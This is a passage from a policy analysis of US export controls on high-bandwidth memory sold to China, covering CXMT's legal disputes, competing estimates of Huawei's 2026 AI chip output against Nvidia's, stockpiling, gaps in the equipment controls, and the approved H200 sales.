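Suppliers already need a licence to sell CXMT items covered by US export law if they know it will use them to make HBM dies, because those dies count as advanced DRAM. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would extend that requirement to its other purchases covered by US export law, including those for ordinary DRAM.

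CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The register does not itself require export licences. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it on after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). In February 2026, the Pentagon published a notice removing the company but withdrew the notice the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

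CXMT sued the Defense Department on 28 August 2026 over its listing on the Pentagon's register. The company says that its chips are for civilian and commercial use, that the Pentagon had no evidence for the listing, and that the decision violated its right to due process. A victory would remove CXMT from the register but would not change which exports to the company need a BIS licence.

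## How much computing power the rule costs China, and whether it works

Analysts estimate the effect of an HBM shortage by converting a supply of stacks into a number of finished AI chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{stacks} \times \text{packaging yield}}{\text{stacks per chip}}$$

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so two million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses. Seven million stacks at a 70% yield are enough for about 610,000.

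The number of chips is only a rough guide to computing power. The newer Ascend 950DT takes four stacks, so two million stacks of the right kind could make 500,000 of them, twice as many as the 910Cs they could make. But a 950DT provides about 0.5 H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100), against about 0.8 for a 910C, so total computing power would be only about 25% higher.

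### Three estimates for 2026

| Estimate | Method | Main assumptions | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Forecast of CXMT's HBM output | 2 million stacks, eight per chip, no smuggling | 250,000–300,000 Huawei chips |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | Best guess at all Chinese HBM output | 7 million stacks, eight per chip, 70% packaging yield | About 600,000 Chinese AI chips |
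| Epoch AI, 2026 | Separate estimate for each source of memory | Chinese HBM, slower memory, the old stockpile and smuggled HBM | 1.5 million Huawei chips, 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM |

The oldest forecast, by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, was close on Chinese HBM if Epoch AI's later figure is right. The match is partly luck, because the forecast assumed 910Cs with 128 GB each, while Epoch AI counts 950DTs with 96 GB, so the later estimate implies roughly a quarter less memory. The two estimates are also not independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

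The forecast was less accurate about Huawei's total output. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than the 805,000 they estimated for 2025, and thought it could not reach a million without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which matches the shipments Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. Half of those chips are 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. The stockpile also lasted longer than they expected. But output of chips with HBM does fall slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000.

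AI Frontiers does not explain how it derived its figure of seven million units, and it calls its estimates highly uncertain. It describes the units as dies, but the arithmetic works only if they are stacks, because seven million dies would fill 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips. The figure now looks high even as a count of stacks, since Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

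Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM starts with the number of wafers used to make it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory, plus all the HBM from XMC, a smaller Chinese company with a tenth of CXMT's output.

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December, and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Without those two assumptions, the calculation would give Huawei nearly a million chips from Chinese HBM instead of 240,000.

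CXMT's yield is also uncertain. In December 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated its HBM3E yield at about 40% and Nomura at about 25%, according to 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. At 40%, CXMT would get 60% more working stacks from the same wafers than at 25%.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The last column below splits that total by memory source, counting each 950 chip of either type as roughly 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as roughly 0.8.

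| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The smuggled share is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

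Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output will be just under 4% of that, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through that year.

H100-equivalents are an awkward unit for judging this rule because they measure arithmetic and ignore memory bandwidth. A 950PR counts for as much as a 950DT, although it would be far slower at generating text. When Epoch AI compares bandwidth instead, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, a smaller gap than in H100-equivalents but still a very large one.

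Smuggling would not close the gap with Nvidia either. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supply to it, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost more than $40 billion, and the real price is probably much higher. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). If a unit holds 36 GB, that is about $110 per gigabyte, and the smuggled memory would cost around $300 billion.

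Memory becomes a smaller part of Huawei's problem over time. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors, which multiply together:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

In 2026, equal access to memory would remove most of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2028, it would still leave Huawei behind by a factor of about nine, because Nvidia's processors are improving faster. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines. By 2028, the restrictions on chipmaking equipment may be holding Huawei back nearly as much as the shortage of HBM.

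The 2028 figures are less certain than those for 2026. They depend partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, and reported plans range from 192 GB to 1 TB.

### How much of the gap the HBM rule causes

To measure how much computing power the HBM rule denies China, one would need to know how many chips China could make without the rule but with every other restriction in place. None of the three estimates covers that case, and the gap between Huawei and Nvidia does not measure the rule's effect either.

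Patel and colleagues come closest to estimating how much computing power China loses because of the rule. They calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies that Chinese factories could produce. But 5 million chips would require 40 million stacks, about three times the stockpile. HBM is scarce worldwide, so Samsung probably couldn't have sold China that much even if the law had allowed it.

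Past purchases suggest a lower figure. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in the nine months before the final rush, when US officials were signalling that controls were coming. At that pace they would have bought 8 million a year. With an 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 800,000 910Cs, or about 640,000 H100-equivalents. These extra chips would have raised Huawei's 2026 output by roughly 70%, but they equal less than 3% of Nvidia's. The estimate could be too high, since companies were already stockpiling, or too low, since Chinese demand has grown.

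Other restrictions complicate even this rough comparison. Limits on chipmaking equipment affect both SMIC's processors and CXMT's memory. Earlier restrictions had ended SK Hynix's direct sales to Huawei.

The effects of these restrictions also cannot be added together, because every chip Huawei makes needs both a processor and memory. Suppose Huawei has processors for 5 million chips and HBM for 300,000. Lifting the HBM rule could then add as many as 4.7 million chips, while more lithography machines would add none. If Huawei had processors for only 300,000 chips, lifting the HBM rule would add no chips. How much computing power China loses because of the rule therefore depends on how well the equipment controls work, and can change from year to year.

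### Stockpiling and gaps in the equipment controls

Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers both support restricting HBM but criticise how the government did it, because Chinese buyers had advance warning. The stockpile of 13 million stacks was enough for about 1 million H100-equivalents after packaging losses, more than Huawei's whole output in 2026. AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls, and accepts that this would leave less time to win over allies.

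The stockpile delayed the rule's effect by at least a year, but it cannot do so indefinitely because the memory is running out and mainly suits older chips. Stockpiling is therefore a good argument against giving advance notice of the rule, but a weaker argument against the rule itself.

They also complain that CXMT can still buy equipment. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to place rush orders. AI Frontiers says BIS kept CXMT off the Entity List after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. It also points out that the rule does not cover machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies without solder that future HBM will probably need.

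Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to nearly double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, to 500,000 wafers a month. But most of that is for ordinary DRAM, and they expect HBM to take only about a fifth of it even in 2028. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027 and will then run into difficulty. If so, the equipment controls have not yet had most of their effect.

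BIS relies on these allies to apply their own controls. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2025) considers cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands the best part of American policy. It opposes broad chip bans and thinks joint limits on the most advanced equipment slow China far more effectively.

### Whether the rule speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

ITIF argues that banning chip exports hastens China's rise. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that a shortage of American AI chips will push China to develop its own chips more effectively. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's national effort to become independent of Western chip technology and argues that controls will not stop China from innovating in the long run. According to Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip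 Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Huawei executives have openly acknowledged that US policy contributed to the company's progress.

Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed and would keep building one if the United States lifted them. CXMT's history supports their argument. The company began in 2016, and Wang and colleagues report that investment funds owned by the city of Hefei paid for about 80% of its first phase.

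These critics are mostly thinking of bans on finished chips, which lead Chinese companies to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia and give Huawei more customers and money for research. The memory rule limits this substitution, because Huawei has fewer chips to sell when it cannot buy HBM.

For CXMT, though, their argument holds. Wang and colleagues think Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it, so the rule gives CXMT customers it would otherwise struggle to win. The shortage also gives China's government more reason to press CXMT to make HBM.

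The extra investment does not make up for the lost imports by 2028, because Epoch AI's estimate of around 1% of Nvidia's output through that year already includes rapid growth at CXMT. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China uses 600,000 wafers a month for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still no more than 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If the rule helped cause growth on that scale, it would have delayed China by a few years but left it with a stronger memory industry afterwards.

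Another possible objection is that China lags in HBM mainly because it started late. Wang and colleagues do not argue this, but some of their evidence suggests it. CXMT was founded in the year that Samsung began mass-producing HBM2, made its first annual profit only in 2025, and still lacks experience in stacking dies. They suspect that limited access to equipment is also holding CXMT back.

The ban on selling HBM stacks works because China lags in making its own, whether CXMT mainly lacks experience or equipment. The cause matters more for how long the lag will last. CXMT can gain experience by making more HBM, and export controls can do little to prevent that. If its main problem is missing equipment, the lag could last much longer.

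### The H200 and China's request in trade talks

The US government has also approved sales of finished chips that contain the memory it restricts. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and BIS changed its licence policy to match in January 2026. AI Frontiers points out that the H200 has much more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips, so its buyers benefit from advanced HBM without importing the stacks separately.

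AI Frontiers also gives the argument for selling American chips to China. Chinese companies that can buy them have less reason to buy Huawei's, and the HBM rule helps by limiting how many chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues, writing before the H200 decision, opposed selling China better American chips until Chinese companies could make comparable ones in volume. They thought such sales would get China through its HBM shortage.

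So far the approvals have led to few deliveries:

- BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).
- In August 2026 the first H200s arrived under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that each buyer must keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.
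- On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The main obstacle to H200 imports appears to be the Chinese government, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has 141 GB of HBM3E and the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Together, those chips hold nearly four times as much HBM as all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2026, and they have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's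 entire output. If Beijing let them in, they would make up for much of the computing power China loses because of the HBM rule.

In the 2025 trade talks, by contrast, Chinese officials reportedly asked for HBM itself, and Patel and colleagues write that the officials also wanted looser controls on the equipment for making it. The request suggests that memory was China's most urgent shortage. It also fits Beijing's later reluctance to import the H200, a finished Nvidia chip, since HBM bought separately would go into Chinese AI chips.

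The request to ease the memory controls does not show how many chips China was losing because of them. Chinese officials may have asked about memory and left out lithography machines because they expected the United States to give way more readily on memory. The account of the request comes from a single research firm that favours stricter controls. Even if it is accurate, it describes Beijing's priorities in 2025, when Huawei still had Korean memory in stock.
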